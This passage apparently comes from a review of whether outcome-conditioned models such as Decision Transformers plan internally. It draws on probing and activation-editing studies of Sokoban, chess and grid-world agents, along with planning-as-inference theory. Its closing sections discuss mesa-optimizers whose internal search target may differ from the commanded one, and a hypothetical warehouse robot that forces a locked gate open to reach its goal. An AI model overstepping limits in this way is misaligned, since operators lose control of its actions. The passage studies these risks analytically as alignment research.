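Much stronger evidence of planning comes from an agent that receives no commanded return. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of the environment or a search procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

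They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting the result influence what the agent does. They first trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether, and in which direction, the agent would later push a box off it. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. Each probe used only the 32 activations for one square and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board.

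The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate as the network kept computing. In some levels, the network first predicted an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, although the evidence for evaluation is mainly examples.

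To test whether the routes guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. The agent normally takes the short path. They edited the activations to mark the short path as unused and to point toward the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long path.

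| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, directions from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, directions from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its routes. The network's weights extend each route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations that travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that carry the routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

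This network computes where pushes would lead and connects the results to a target, which supplies the two premises missing for Bloom's transformer. However, the desired result is always to get every box onto a target, and a user cannot ask for a different one. The network also learned from rewards, whereas a Decision Transformer imitates recordings. The Sokoban results show that training can produce planning in a network that nobody designed to plan, but they don't show that a Decision Transformer plans toward a commanded return.

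### Computing the right move and playing another

Chess provides evidence that a model can compute consequences without acting on them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the part of the chess engine Leela that proposes moves, without the engine's usual search. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe on the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activations on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and signs that the network computes several lines of play.

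Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then read off the move that each layer of the network would choose. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Leela also has an output that forecasts the game's result, and in 97.0% of the puzzles this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. Later layers had shifted toward safer play, and when the researchers steered the network against that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

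A probe that finds accurate forecasts in a Decision Transformer would therefore leave open whether the forecasts decide its actions.

### A language-model agent with a goal in its prompt

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a grid written out as text and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% in 15 × 15 grids.

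The goal in the prompt was only one influence on the model's moves. One set of grids contained a key but no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, and it reached about 70% accuracy. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one, as if the model had planned well on an inaccurate map. Some of this agreement must be chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. The agreement was 88.4% in grids with few walls and only 37.4% in mazes.

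Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once. Using activations from before the model's written reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. With activations from after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but a probe could beat that by detecting only the general direction of the goal, because consecutive moves on a path often go in the same direction.

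The causal tests were inconclusive. Patching activations from a different grid into a single layer at the positions where the probes worked did not change the model's actions. Patching had an effect only when it covered all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the model's answer. So the activations contain information about the goal and some about upcoming moves, but the study does not establish that the model chooses its moves by comparing their results with the goal. Some of the planning may also happen in the written reasoning, which can be read without a probe.

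### Planning stored in the weights

These tests are meant to detect planning at run time, but one could object that the planning already happened during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers on positions from 10 million chess games that the engine Stockfish had evaluated using search. The largest has 270 million parameters and performs no explicit search, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. It also solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in the training data, so it had clearly learned more than a list of positions. It was still weaker than Stockfish.

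Whether this counts as planning depends on what the weights store. The 270-million-parameter model predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. The system therefore chooses by comparing forecasts, even though they come from training instead of a search. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that predicts Stockfish's move directly. That version doesn't need forecasts, because Stockfish compared the moves before training began. A standard Decision Transformer also learns from actions, so strong performance alone doesn't show that it has stored forecasts.

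Giving a model extra time to compute can help distinguish search from stored answers. The type of Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied solves 4.7% more levels if it processes the first observation ten times before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that such a network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. A standard Decision Transformer makes only one pass per action, so it cannot take extra passes before acting. But the chess results show that a single pass through enough layers can include some look-ahead.

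### Conditioning on success as a form of planning

A more theoretical objection is that outcome-conditioned models plan by definition. Researchers have long treated planning as inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the task as inferring actions consistent with preferred outcomes. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) expresses planning for a goal as conditioning on a start state and a goal state, which sounds much like what a goal-conditioned model learns to do.

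Conditioning and planning can lead to different actions. In the three-round game from Douglas and colleagues, a model conditioned on winning usually opens with a heart, while a planner would always open with a diamond because it can then play two more.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, explain the difference mathematically. They write each type of inference as a search for the distribution over states $x_t$ and actions $a_t$ that best balances reward, the environment's probabilities and entropy, a measure of randomness. Ordinary conditioning corresponds to marginal inference, and its entropy term differs from that of planning by

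$$H_{\text{marginal}} - H_{\text{planning}} = \sum_t H(a_t \mid x_t)$$

The right-hand side measures how random the actions are. Marginal inference therefore favours an opening with many winning continuations, while planning counts only the best continuation. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the types of inference people usually use for planning are adequate only when the environment has little randomness.

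Other versions of planning as inference differ in what they condition on or how they do it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that a common form of reinforcement learning is exact inference in deterministic environments but needs an approximation called variational inference in random ones. Russo explains that this approximation keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and changes only the policy, so the agent can't assume that random outcomes will go its way. Methods based on it improve the policy over many rounds, whereas success conditioning updates β once, by Bayes' rule. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) infers whole policies and weights them by their expected return, which favours the safe action in the safe-or-gamble example.

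Even where conditioning gives the same actions as planning, the objection concerns which policy is correct, not how a network computes it. By Russo's theorem, for instance, a model can solve an optimisation problem just by copying successful recordings. It is reasonable to call the training target a plan in this sense, but that doesn't imply that the activations contain forecasts or that a user could change the plan by editing the activations.

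### Routes without values

A negative result from a value probe wouldn't rule out planning either, because a planner can represent routes or subgoals instead of a number. In Sokoban every step costs 0.1 points, so a longer route is worth less. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that the route activations do not reflect this. The network prefers short routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two paths. They see some resemblance to a value function, since the activations spread good and bad news along a route, but a probe for expected return could easily miss the plan in these channels. (The network also has a separate value output, which its designers trained.)

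Some outcome-conditioned models produce explicit routes. *Planning Transformer* (2024) adds planning tokens to a goal-conditioned transformer, and its plans closely match the paths that a simulated ant later takes through a maze. In one maze, the model without plans scored 41 and an ordinary Decision Transformer scored 0. Adding plans improved the score in every environment. When the command is a place, researchers should therefore look for a route to it as well as for the probability of arriving.

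### When the command is out of reach

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that commands the model cannot meet may take it outside its training distribution. These commands are still useful because the explanations make different predictions about them.

Suppose the warehouse has a left bay with 10 parcels and a right bay with 4. In the recordings, high returns came from the left bay. Now a locked gate blocks the left bay, and the user enters 10.

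| Explanation | What the robot does | What the activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from command and local features to actions | goes left, unless it has learned a rule for locked gates | the command and the gate, but no result for either bay |
| Forecasts stored in the weights | goes right, if the forecasts allow for the gate | about 0 for the left bay and 4 for the right |
| Search over routes | goes right if it can fall back on a lesser result, and otherwise may stall | a route to the left bay that breaks off at the gate |
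| Exact conditioning on a return of 10 | undefined, because no recording with a locked gate returned 10 | no prediction |

If the robot goes left and pushes against the gate, it is probably following a rule. Going right is harder to interpret, since forecasts, search or a rule about gates could each produce it. The experimenter could make a rule about gates useless by blocking the bay in a way that never occurred in the recordings but whose effect could be inferred from them, for example with a row of shelves that appeared elsewhere in the warehouse. Patching could then test directly whether the network compares forecasts with the command. If it does, replacing the forecast of 0 for the left bay with 10 should send the robot left.

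### Simulator or agent

Bloom describes Decision Transformers as "simultaneously simulators, small transformers and RL agents". On the simulator view, the model reproduces how the recorded agents behaved when they got the commanded return, so the same weights can play like an expert or a beginner. In Bloom's grid, they produced one agent that heads for the goal and another that avoids it, so it would make little sense to ask which the model itself is trying to do.

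The agent view starts from the whole system at run time. The program keeps the command in place and feeds back states and rewards, and the system can steer toward the commanded result despite obstacles. The network may also contain a planner, because one way to predict the actions of agents that plan is to plan as they do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, a network that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. Their work makes a planner inside a Decision Transformer more plausible, although nobody has found one in the small models that Bloom analysed.

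Both views can be right about the same model, since simulating a planner may require planning. In that case, the model's search could have a different target from the commanded one. For example, a model might be trained on recordings of skilled robots that always tried to collect 10 parcels but got only 4 on days when a conveyor belt broke down. Given the command 4, the model might simulate a robot that is still trying to collect 10. If the belt is working, it could collect far more than 4.

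The distinction matters for safety because some proposals rely on redirecting a model's search. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth suggests using interpretability tools to find the target of a model's internal search and replace it with the one people want. Anyone can change the return commanded of a Decision Transformer, but this redirects a search only if the model plans toward that return. If the command is only a label for imitation, changing it selects another pattern of behaviour, including habits that happened to go with the new return. For example, if the recorded robots that collected two parcels also tended to crash into shelves, a model commanded to collect two would tend to crash too. A planner with the same target could collect two parcels without crashing and then stop.

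Successfully steering a model doesn't prove that it searches for a way to reach a target. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels that track the location of a piece of cheese in a maze, and could influence where the network went by changing a single activation. They describe the network as pursuing several context-dependent goals. However, a network that simply moves toward whatever location those channels mark, without searching for a route, would respond to the edits in the same way.

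An internal estimate would also affect safety. A network that forecasts 4 under a command of 10 could detect that it will fall short. An operator who could read the forecast might stop the robot before it wastes an hour at a locked gate or damages something. If the network also searches for ways to reach 10, it might find one the operator never considered, such as forcing the gate open. A model that only imitates could force the gate too, but mainly if the recorded robots had done so.
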